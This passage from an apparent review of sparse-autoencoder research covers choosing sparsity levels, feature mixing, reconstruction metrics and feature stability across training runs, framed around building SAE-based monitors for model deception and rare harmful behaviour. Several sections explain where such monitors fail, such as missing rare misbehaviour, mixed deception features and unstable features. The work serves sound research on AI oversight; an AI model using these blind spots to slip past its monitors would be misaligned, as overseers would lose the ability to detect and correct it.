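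Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept feature 2 fixed in this calculation. If it can move too, the loss falls to zero, with feature 1 pointing along A and feature 2 pointing halfway between A and B. This dictionary reconstructs every input perfectly with one active feature, but no feature represents B by itself, and the feature for A is off whenever B is present.

They also prove a general version for TopK SAEs. Take two concepts, $i$ and $j$, with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$. Let $P$ be the probability that feature $i$ fires while concept $j$ is present but its feature misses the top $k$. If feature $i$ tilts towards concept $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the expected loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes at the rate

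$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j]$$

where the average covers only those cases. In the example, $P$ is 0.4 and both strengths are 1, so the rate is −0.8. The rate is negative whenever the budget squeezes out a concept that is present, which means that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum.

The proof doesn't fully explain the experiments. It covers SAEs without biases, and because both strengths are positive, it always predicts positive mixing. In the experiments, the mixing had the same sign as the correlation, probably because the trained SAEs had a decoder bias. That bias can supply the average amount of a missing concept, so the features only have to account for how far the concept is above or below its average when they fire.

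### Estimating the right L0 on a real model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require knowing the concepts. If many features contain some of the same concept, their directions become more alike. For example, two otherwise perpendicular features whose directions each have a component of 0.3 along a shared concept have a cosine similarity of 0.09. The researchers average the size of the similarity over every pair of decoder directions in a dictionary of width $n$:

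$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

To use the measure, a researcher trains SAEs at many L0s and looks for the L0 with the lowest $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$. In the larger toy model, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. For an SAE with only 25 features for the 50 concepts, the minimum was near 7.6, the average number of active concepts among the 25 most common. A narrower dictionary therefore needs a lower L0.

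The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. As an independent check, they trained classifiers limited to 16 SAE features on more than 100 labelled tasks. On both models, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and the classifiers did best near that value.

One study put the right L0 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at 200 to 250. It also found that most public SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, had an L0 below 100. If the estimate holds more widely, most SAEs in common use are too sparse and have mixed features. This is plausible but not established, because the estimate comes from a few layers of two small models, and the public SAEs cover different models, layers and widths.

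The method has other limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge:

- On Gemma-2-2B's layer 5, the curve is nearly flat over a wide range of L0s, and its lowest point is somewhere in the flat part. The figure of 200 comes from the bend where the curve starts to rise steeply. The method is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one.
- The match with classifier performance is imperfect, especially at high L0s.
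- One L0 may not suit every feature. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed cleaner than at 200 while others seemed more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each feature, did much better than BatchTopK at high L0s.
- The method requires training a whole series of SAEs. An automatic version that adjusts L0 during training worked well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on real ones.

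### The best L0 depends on the task

Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with L0s from 20 to 1,000, and different tests favoured different settings.

| Test | L0 that tended to do best |
|---|---|
| Predicting where a feature fires from its description | Low |
| Classifying text with a few features | Moderate |
| Avoiding absorption | High |
| Reconstructing activations | High |
| Changing one fact while leaving related facts alone | Above 400 |

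They suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. This is lower than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate, partly because they considered how easily people can describe the features. Some evidence favours the higher figure for a detector. When Karvonen and colleagues limited classifiers to a single feature, the best scores among their widest dictionaries came from ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200.

Artificial data shows more directly how L0 affects a detector. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 known concepts, of which 34 are active on average, and the SAEs in the study had 4,096 features and L0s from 15 to 45. As L0 rose, features caught more of the cases they should (higher recall), but a larger share of their firings were wrong (lower precision). No L0 setting gave both high recall and high precision. The best SAE had an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained on the same activations.

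The best L0 for learning a feature's direction can also differ from the best L0 for making the feature fire on the right cases. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the same artificial data. At high L0s, the features' directions still matched the true ones well, but in most SAE designs the features fired less accurately once L0 rose past a clear optimum.

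This suggests erring toward a higher L0 for a monitor. Both studies counted a feature as firing whenever its activation was above zero. A monitor can use a higher threshold, which would remove some of the false alarms that a high L0 causes but wouldn't fix a feature whose direction mixes two concepts.

The effect of L0 on steering is less clear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixed features explain many of the disappointing steering results, because amplifying one pushes the model towards several concepts at once, sometimes in combinations that never occur. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found signs that both sparse and dense SAEs can steer a model, and got much better results by changing how it labelled the features. Poor labels, rather than L0, may therefore explain some of the disappointing results.

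### One SAE for several sparsity levels

Training an SAE for each L0 is expensive, and some newer designs try to avoid it. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, train a single SAE to work at every L0 up to a maximum $K$. For each token, their method, HierarchicalTopK, ranks the features by activation and averages the error from using only the strongest one, the strongest two, and so on:

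$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_j$ is reconstructed from the $j$ most active features. These features vary from token to token, unlike the nested groups in a Matryoshka SAE.

The researchers tested the method on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 features and a maximum L0 of 128. At every L0 up to 128, the single SAE reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at 32, 64 and 128. Its features were about as easy to describe at 128 as at 32, whereas those of the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs became harder to describe as L0 rose. The single SAE took about as long to train as an ordinary TopK SAE. Lowering $k$ on a finished TopK SAE worked less well, partly because many more of its features almost never fired.

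These results make it possible to compare L0s with less compute, but they don't show that the features are right at any of them. The study had no known concepts to compare against and did not measure mixing. The loss may even encourage mixing, since it rewards good reconstruction with one, two or three features, and tilting a feature improves reconstruction most when so few are active. The maximum L0 of 128 is also below the 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for the same layer, though they used a narrower dictionary. Measuring $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ on a HierarchicalTopK SAE and on ordinary ones would be an easy first check.

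*AdaptiveK* (2025) varies the sparsity by input instead. A linear probe estimates how complex each input is, and the SAE uses more features for more complex inputs. This needs only one training run, but someone still has to choose the minimum and maximum number of features. If the maximum is too low, training still favors mixing features.

### What to report about a monitor

A team that builds a monitor from an SAE feature should report results across a range of L0s. If it reports only one, a reader can't tell whether the feature is robust or the team happened to pick the L0 at which it looked best.

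A deception feature's precision and recall can also differ greatly between sparsity settings without showing which setting is better. Suppose a model gives a million answers, of which 1,000 are lies. At an L0 of 50, the feature catches 70% of the lies and fires on 0.1% of the honest answers, so reviewers see 700 lies and about 1,000 false alarms. At an L0 of 200, it catches 90% of the lies but fires on 1% of the honest answers, so they see 900 lies and about 10,000 false alarms. The second setting could still be better, because raising the activation threshold might remove most of the false alarms and still catch more than 700 lies. To find out, the team has to compare the settings at the same false-alarm rate.

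A reasonable series would be L0s of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400, with the width and training data held fixed and at least two training runs at each setting. For each L0, the team should choose the best feature and its threshold on one set of labelled examples, then report on a second set:

- the share of lies caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, broken down by kind of lie
- the score of a linear probe on the same examples
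- the value of $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$, to show whether the chosen L0 is in the range where mixing is likely

A feature that scores well at L0 values of 100, 200 and 400 is a much safer choice than one that scores well only at 100. A team that relies on public SAEs may not be able to run the whole series, since most have an L0 below 100. It should then list the settings it could test and check the chosen feature for mixing, for instance by measuring how often it fires on honest text about subjects that often come up alongside lies.

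## What reconstruction error shows and what it misses

Researchers usually judge a new SAE by its explained variance and loss recovered, which need no labelled examples. Poor scores show that the SAE has lost something the model uses. But both metrics are averages over ordinary text, so an SAE with good scores may still have lost the information a safety team needs.

### One direction can dominate explained variance

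Explained variance gives more weight to large components, and in some language models one direction varies far more than all the others combined. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the total variance but, when the dominant direction is excluded, leave 33% of the remaining variance unexplained.

Let $w$ be the share of the variance that lies along the dominant direction. The SAE reproduces that direction almost exactly, so nearly all of its error lies elsewhere, and

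$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1-w}$$

For the Qwen SAEs, the dominant direction accounts for about 890 times as much variance as everything else combined, so its share of the total, $w$, is about 99.9%. An SAE that reproduced only this direction would score 0.999. Across the models in the study, SAEs with 64 active features left 12% to 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. A team can avoid the distortion by removing the dominant direction before calculating the score.

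### Loss recovered has an easy baseline

A direction affects loss recovered only to the extent that the model's predictions depend on it. But the metric's baseline is the model with the activations set to zero, which makes almost any reconstruction look better than it is. If the loss is 2.0 (in natural-log units) for the intact model, 12.0 with the activations zeroed and 2.2 with the reconstruction, loss recovered is 98%.

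To judge whether the missing 0.2 matters, Gao and colleagues proposed calculating how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the model running on the SAE's reconstructions. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a loss 10% higher corresponds to $1.1^{-20}$, or about 15%, of the compute. A model running on the reconstructions of the SAE that recovers 98% of the loss is therefore only as good as one trained with about 15% of the compute. The same kind of arithmetic explains how their GPT-4 SAE can have a high loss recovered and still match only 10% of GPT-4's training compute. GPT-4 is old, but zeroing the residual stream is just as easy a baseline to beat in newer models.

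The compute figure gives a better sense of scale, but it is still an average. GPT-4 with a reconstruction inserted also differs from a smaller GPT-4. It may have kept most of its rare knowledge and become worse at punctuation, or the reverse, and the compute figure would be the same either way.

Any score based on loss can also miss changes in behavior, because loss depends only on the probability of the word that actually came next. Suppose the intact model gives that word 30% and "sorry" 60%, while the model with the reconstruction in place gives that word 30% and "sure" 60%. The loss is the same, but the model would now usually comply where it used to refuse. KL divergence would detect the change because it compares the two sets of probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

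Squared error predicts damage to the model's output within a family of similar SAEs. When Gao and colleagues varied only the width, both KL divergence and the rise in loss followed a clean power law in the squared error. The relationship did not hold when they changed the number of active features in an SAE after training. TopK SAEs also did less damage to predictions than other designs with the same squared error.

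### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstruction error is far from random, so a team can't treat it as a small amount of noise spread evenly over everything. They fitted linear regressions to predict an SAE's error from the original activation, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The regressions typically explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size and, depending on the SAE, between 15% and 72% of the error vector itself.

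The researchers call the predictable part of the vector linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. Linear error shrinks as the dictionary widens, which suggests that this error contains concepts the dictionary doesn't have features for yet. In the middle layers, nonlinear error stayed about the same at every width when L0 was fixed. A better method of choosing the active features cut the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Nonlinear error may be the floor in Gao and colleagues' scaling formula, in which case widening the dictionary won't remove it.

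Modest evidence suggests that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind. When the researchers trained a new SAE on each part, 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the linear error remained unexplained, and the features from the nonlinear part were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both parts worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

Wide SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as narrow ones, so a wider dictionary may not fix large errors on transcripts of a model lying. SAEs also reconstruct tokens early in a text more easily, which is why Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each passage. An evaluation on short prompts can therefore understate an SAE's average error on long conversations.

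The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Earlier work on GPT-2 small found that SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than random changes of the same length, which looked like a serious defect. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that this comparison was unfair because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They instead compared SAE errors with the difference between two randomly generated activations with realistic statistics. The two changed the model's predictions by about the same amount, although this varied by layer.

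SAE errors are therefore not unusually harmful for their size, but errors of the same size can still have very different effects. The paper also covers end-to-end SAEs, which researchers train to preserve the model's output rather than its activations. These generally have large squared errors but little effect on predictions, so a ranking by explained variance would put them near the bottom.

A particular behaviour can depend heavily on what the SAE leaves out. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, which reports preliminary results from an AI Safety Camp project, studied how Gemma-2-2B picks the verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers kept about a thousand of the most influential features and error terms and replaced everything else with its average value. Removing the residual stream's error terms did far more damage than removing those of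 the other components.

On prompts where the full model was confident, the thousand selected items preserved an average of 53% of its preference for the right verb. They worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

### Lower error and better behaviour

Two studies from 2026 found little sign that lower reconstruction error brings better behaviour, so the SAE with the lowest error may not be the safest choice for explaining or controlling a model.

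*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same point in Gemma-3 1B on how well the effects of changing features separately predict the effect of changing several together. Across three language tasks, unexplained variance had correlations of only −0.01 to −0.11 with how often the prediction had the wrong sign. A measure based on the features' effects on the output had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43. Explained variance would therefore be almost no help to a team choosing among these SAEs to steer a model with several features at once.

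*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) trained 48 crosscoders, SAE variants that learn one dictionary for two models. Replacing a model's activations with the reconstruction made it call tools correctly more often in all 48 cases. The correlation between the size of the improvement and the training error was only 0.08, though the 95% confidence interval (−0.21 to 0.36) allows for a moderate relationship.

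For an auditor, better tool use with the reconstruction in place is a failure of fidelity, because the model behaves differently from the one people will use. The researchers suggest that the reconstruction may improve tool use by filtering out noise.

### A test with 3,200 known concepts

None of these studies can show whether the features are right, because that requires data whose underlying concepts are known. Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated artificial activations from 3,200 concepts, each assigned a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 concepts were active at a time, with strengths that varied moderately around 1. They gave every SAE the correct width (3,200) and L0 (20), and counted a concept as recovered if the direction of at least one feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

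In a version of the data where all 3,200 concepts were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. BatchTopK, for instance, found 3. TopK recovered 99.9%. The researchers think TopK's strict limit on each activation leaves less room for alternative codes.

In the other version, concepts appeared at realistic frequencies, from about one activation in 16 for the most common to one in 316,000 for the rarest. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

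The range of concept frequencies explains much of this. The researchers sampled the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 9% of concepts account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. A dictionary can therefore leave out the rarer half of the concepts and lose very little explained variance.

The percentages from this test are poor estimates for a real dictionary, for several reasons. The test's concepts occur independently, whereas real ones are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder, and TopK also recovered concepts best on the correlated data of *SynthSAEBench*. But the artificial space may have unusually many active concepts for its size. Twenty active concepts in 100 dimensions is a ratio of 20%, while an L0 of 200 in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would be about 9%.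 The success of TopK also doesn't carry over to real activations, where TopK SAEs with partly random, frozen weights did about as well as trained ones. The test does show that an SAE can reach an explained variance of 0.71 while missing more than 90% of the concepts.

Even perfect reconstruction can go with wrong features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three concepts in two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension. At strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is

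$$0.5\,(1,0) + 1.0\,(0,1) + 0.8\,(0,-1) = (0.5,\ 0.2)$$

An SAE with the three correct directions gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This reconstructs (0.5, 0.2) exactly, but the third concept seems absent and the second seems weaker than the first. The two opposing concepts have cancelled out in the activation itself, so this is not really a fault in the SAE, and the model's later layers receive the same ambiguous activation. Cui and colleagues prove that a simplified SAE recovers every concept exactly if the concepts are so sparse that two are rarely active together. They find no such guarantee in general.

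### A certificate for the reconstruction

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) try to base a mathematical guarantee on reconstruction quality. They derive an upper limit on a model's true average loss from measurements of the model with an SAE inserted. If the limit is low enough, the SAE must have preserved some of what the model uses to predict text.

They first run 2.24 million tokens of web text through the model and collect a pool of every feature that was among the 64 strongest on at least one token. They then take measurements on $N$ new sequences of 32 tokens. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

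$$R(M) \le \hat R(h) + \hat\epsilon + \Delta\hat\eta + \Delta s, \qquad s = \frac{2\sqrt{\ln(3/\delta)} + \sqrt{\ln(6/\delta)}}{\sqrt{2N}}$$

- $R(M)$ is the intact model's true average loss, in bits per token.
- $\hat R(h)$ is the measured loss when a reconstruction built only from the pool replaces the activations at one layer.
- $\hat\epsilon$ is the average size of the difference in loss between the intact model and the model with an unrestricted reconstruction.
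- $\hat\eta$ is the share of new sequences that call for a feature outside the pool. $\Delta$ is the largest difference in loss that any sequence can have, so $\Delta\hat\eta$ assumes the worst for each of them.
- $\Delta s$ allows for sampling error and shrinks as $N$ grows.

$\Delta$ is finite because the researchers mix every prediction half and half with a uniform guess, which limits how large the loss can get. For Llama-3-8B, $\Delta$ is about 17 bits. At layer 30, with 10,000 sequences and $\delta = 0.05$, the terms are 6.2 + 0.9 + 0.05 + 0.75, which add up to 7.9 bits.

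Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call the certificate non-vacuous if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss of a uniform guess over Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The table shows their results by layer, and its third column gives the value that the certificate approaches with unlimited evaluation data. The intact model's loss is 5.29 bits.

| Layer | Loss with the reconstruction | Lowest possible certificate | Tokens with the same top prediction |
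|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 26.29 | 1% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 25.24 | 0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 19.32 | 15% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 12.52 | 36% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 10.72 | 47% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 10.55 | 50% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 7.17 | 67% |

The certificate is vacuous at layers 4 to 16 no matter how much data is used. The later layers do better because their reconstructions are more accurate and the rest of the model amplifies the errors less. GPT-2 small showed little difference between layers, so depth doesn't always matter this much. The Llama SAEs may also be better than they appear in the table, since they were built for 192 active features and the researchers kept only 64.

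The test is very easy to pass. The certificate includes the SAE's damage twice, once in $\hat R(h)$ and again in $\hat\epsilon$, so with plenty of data it is roughly $5.29 + 2\hat\epsilon$. It stays below 16.97 as long as $\hat\epsilon$ is under about 5.8 bits. An extra loss of 5.8 bits per token typically divides the smoothed probability of the right token by more than 50.

Layer 20, for example, passes even though the reconstruction changes the model's top prediction on 64% of tokens and lowers its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 63% to 44%. At the layers chosen for the main comparison, the certificate also stayed non-vacuous when the researchers replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones. The measured gap in loss is more informative than whether a layer passes. For someone who only wants to bound the model's loss, measuring the intact model gives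 a tighter bound.

The certificate also doesn't test what the features mean, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal place outside its scope. Swapping the labels of all 131,072 features would not change it. The researchers showed that reconstruction gets much worse if each activation is paired with the wrong decoder direction, but they point out that a dictionary of uninterpretable features could behave the same way.

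### What reconstruction can rule out

A side experiment at layer 30 shows how little rare features contribute to an average. It removed every feature that had fired fewer than 50 times in the 2.24 million calibration tokens, which excluded another 17,000 features, or 13% of the dictionary. In 89% of the new sequences, at least one excluded feature would have been among the strongest, yet the loss with the reconstruction rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. The certificate rose from 7.9 to 22.9 bits because it is calculated using the worst case for missing features, but this calculation can't cover a concept that never had a feature.

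A behaviour can disappear in the same way. Suppose a model does something harmful on one token in 100,000. SAE A reconstructs those tokens as well as any others. SAE B explains none of the variance on them and raises their loss by 10 nats, which makes the harmful token about 22,000 times less likely. Explained variance on ordinary tokens is 0.80, and the other figures come from the earlier example.

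| Measure | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.800000 | 0.799992 |
| Loss with the reconstruction | 2.2000 | 2.2001 |
| Loss recovered | 98.000% | 97.999% |

If the change in loss has a standard deviation of 1 from token to token, an evaluation on a million tokens has a standard error of 0.001, ten times the difference between the two SAEs. A model that writes a billion tokens a day would still do the harmful thing 10,000 times, and a monitor built on SAE B would have no signal for detecting it.

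On 500 labelled examples of the behaviour, the same difference would be 10 per token, which would be obvious. A team should therefore measure reconstruction on the behaviour it cares about as well as on ordinary text. It can replace the activations at every token of those examples with their reconstructions and check whether the model still shows the harmful behaviour.

If the behaviour stops when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, the SAE has failed to preserve something the behaviour depends on, and the team can't treat inactive features as evidence that the behaviour is absent. If the behaviour continues, the reconstruction has kept the necessary information. That information may still be spread over dozens of features with unrelated labels, so the team still doesn't know whether any single feature reliably detects the behaviour. Training a linear probe on the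 reconstruction error is a useful further check. If the probe can pick out the harmful cases, the SAE is discarding information that a monitor could have used.

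## Whether features recur across training runs and beat random controls

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed between runs. Two runs shared only about 30% of their features.

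If a deception feature disappears when the SAE is retrained with a different seed, it is hard to argue that the feature is part of how the model works. Explained variance won't reveal this problem, because two runs can reconstruct activations equally well with different features. Researchers therefore retrain the SAE to see whether its features recur, and compare it with controls in which some of the weights stay random.

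### Two runs of the same SAE

Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two SAEs one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features and trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, shared 42% of their features.

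The similarities fell into a high group and a low group, so the split between shared and unshared features is less arbitrary than the use of a cutoff might suggest. Adding more runs slowly reduced the share of unmatched features. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given a short description of this feature, a language model could predict where it fired with 87% accuracy. The most similar feature in the other SAE fired on fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Unshared features were harder to describe on average, but a single run misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

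Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. If the same feature appears in two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the shared seed may explain part of the agreement.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

A comparison of two runs can't distinguish a feature that nearly always recurs from one that happened to recur once. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. For feature $i$ of one SAE, they estimated the reappearance probability as the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a similar decoder direction:

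$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j\, \cos\big(d_i^{(0)},\, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the feature's direction, $d_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in run $k$, and the term in the sum is 1 if run $k$ has a match and 0 otherwise.

The mean was about 0.75. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the rule is more lenient because it ignores the encoder. The model and the SAE's position in it also differ. Letting features share a partner instead of matching them one-to-one made almost no difference.

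The researchers call a feature stable if its estimated probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The shares depended on the SAE design:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
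| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |

(Another table in the paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for what appears to be the same TopK setting with an L0 of 64.)

Unstable features had little effect on the model's average performance. The researchers compared deleting a random group of stable features with deleting a group of unstable ones four times as large. They made the unstable group larger because unstable features fire less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. By those averages, the unstable group had about 1.6 times as many total firings as the stable group, but deleting it worsened explained variance and next-token loss much less.

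Stable and unstable features also responded to different things. Descriptions of unstable features usually concerned spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while descriptions of stable features more often concerned phrases, grammar or meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could tell the two apart with 88% accuracy.

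As the researchers increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

### Why match rates vary so much

A match rate means little without the similarity cutoff. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, while a similarity of 0.9 requires them to be within 26 degrees. Li (2026) used the stricter cutoff in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, a study of how features at one layer affect features at the next. The study compared decoder directions at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model:

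| Runs compared | Width | Activations trained on | Features with a match at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | 16,384 | 200 million | 19.8% |
| Same seed, different data order | 16,384 | 200 million | 30.0% |
| Different seeds | 2,048 | 101 million | 30.7% |
| Different seeds, 12,288 activations repeated | 16,384 | 33 million | 0.004% |
| Different seeds, 12,288 activations repeated | 2,048 | 33 million | 0.3% |

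The narrower dictionary matched better despite about half as much training, perhaps because a wide dictionary has more ways to divide the same material. But the narrow SAEs also used 25 active features per token instead of 32, so width may not explain the whole difference. Paulo and Belrose varied only width on Pythia-160M and also found less overlap in wider dictionaries. Wider dictionaries aren't always less stable, however. When Gerasimov and colleagues widened their SAEs from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

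The last two rows show that long training can't replace varied data. Those SAEs trained on the same 12,288 activations about 2,700 times. The wide ones, which had more features than distinct activations to learn from, ended with less than one matching feature on average.

The amount of training matters because features start in random directions and can take a long time to leave them. Korznikov and colleagues observed this in a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B. After 5% of training, the SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, but most of its decoder directions had hardly moved.

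If features move slowly from their random starts, two runs could look more different than they are. Suppose each run has a feature for the same concept, with a similarity of 0.8 to its own random start and 0.6 to the concept. The two random starts are almost perpendicular, so the similarity between the features is only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. They would fail to match at either cutoff even though both had moved towards the same concept. A shared seed makes runs look more alike than they are. Li's two runs with the same seed began with identical dictionaries, and the match rate fell to 30% as they diverged under different data orders.

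A team that reports a match rate should give the cutoff, the matching rule, the width, the L0 and the amount of training, and say whether the runs used different seeds.

### Rare misbehaviour

A feature for rare misbehaviour is probably more likely than most to be unstable. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested such a feature. It is based partly on GPT-2, where unstable features fired less often than stable ones. Paulo and Belrose also found that the features that fired least often were the least likely to appear in other runs, although some unshared features fired frequently. A lack of training examples is a plausible cause. A behaviour that occurs once in 100 million tokens appears about ten times in a billion tokens of training, which gives the SAE very little data to move a feature away from its random start.

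The evidence has a large gap because the unstable features in GPT-2 were unlike the misbehaviour a safety team might worry about. They fired on about one token in 550 on average, far more often than such misbehaviour occurs, and most of them concerned spelling.

Unstable features have little effect on loss, but they could still matter for safety, because a rare feature barely changes average loss even when it is the only sign of sabotage.

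Training a few more SAEs may not find the feature either. If a feature has a 5% chance of appearing in each run, there is only a 40% chance that at least one of ten new runs will include it. The absence of a deception feature from one dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

Detection claims depend less on whether a feature recurs across training runs, because a team can test a saved feature on labelled examples. Retraining can still add evidence. If five new dictionaries each contain a feature that detects the same lies, the result doesn't depend on one lucky seed, even if the features' directions differ.

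### Should researchers report consistency?

*Mechanistic interpretability should prioritize feature consistency in sparse autoencoders* is both the title and the position of a 2026 paper by Song, Muhamed and colleagues. One way to act on it would be a reporting standard that requires anyone who names a feature to report how often it recurs across training runs. The case for such a standard is strong in safety work, because two auditors who examine the same model should not reach different conclusions because they chose different seeds, and a developer should not be able to retrain an SAE until an awkward feature disappears.

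The main objection is that different sets of features can describe the same thing equally well. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, with every hour equally common. One SAE might learn features for midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and combine neighbouring ones to represent the hours in between. Another might learn 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m. Both reconstruct every hour perfectly, use at most two features at a time and have the same average sparsity penalty. But the closest features in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.5, so none of them match. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) make a general version of this argument in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*

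Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Individual unstable features rarely recurred, but as a group they occupied much the same subspace in every run. That subspace's effective dimension was about 60% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for stable features. They also built artificial data with 80 ordinary concepts and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary concepts in nearly every run, while a feature from the plane had about a 25% chance of recurring.

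The artificial data shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it explains most of those in GPT-2. A subspace with more than 450 effective dimensions is also much less specific than a plane. The researchers acknowledge that some unstable features may have other causes.

Li provides more direct evidence by rebuilding each decoder direction from one run as a weighted sum of directions from another. A single direction was enough for 20% of them, and sums of 2 to 32 directions worked for another 51%. The method could not rebuild the remaining 29% closely enough. It rebuilt almost none of the directions after a random rotation of the second dictionary, so having many directions to choose from does not alone explain the result. Much of what looks new in one run is therefore present in another as a combination of directions.

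Encoder weights, which determine when a feature fires, were much harder to rebuild, and the attempt failed for 76% of them. These weights came from the next layer, so the comparison with decoder directions isn't exact, but it suggests that a monitor may depend on the seed more than decoder matching implies. Even when a second run covers the same subspace, an overseer still has to work out which combination of that run's features corresponds to the original feature.

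A consistency standard could also favor the wrong dictionaries. Overlap tends to be higher in narrower and sparser SAEs, but narrow dictionaries merge correlated concepts, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that setting L0 too low also mixes them. Both faults reduce the training loss, so separate runs are likely to repeat them. Absorption reduces the loss too, so a deception feature that doesn't activate on any lie about files could recur in all 96 runs. Researchers should report consistency, but they shouldn't choose a dictionary just because it is the most consistent.

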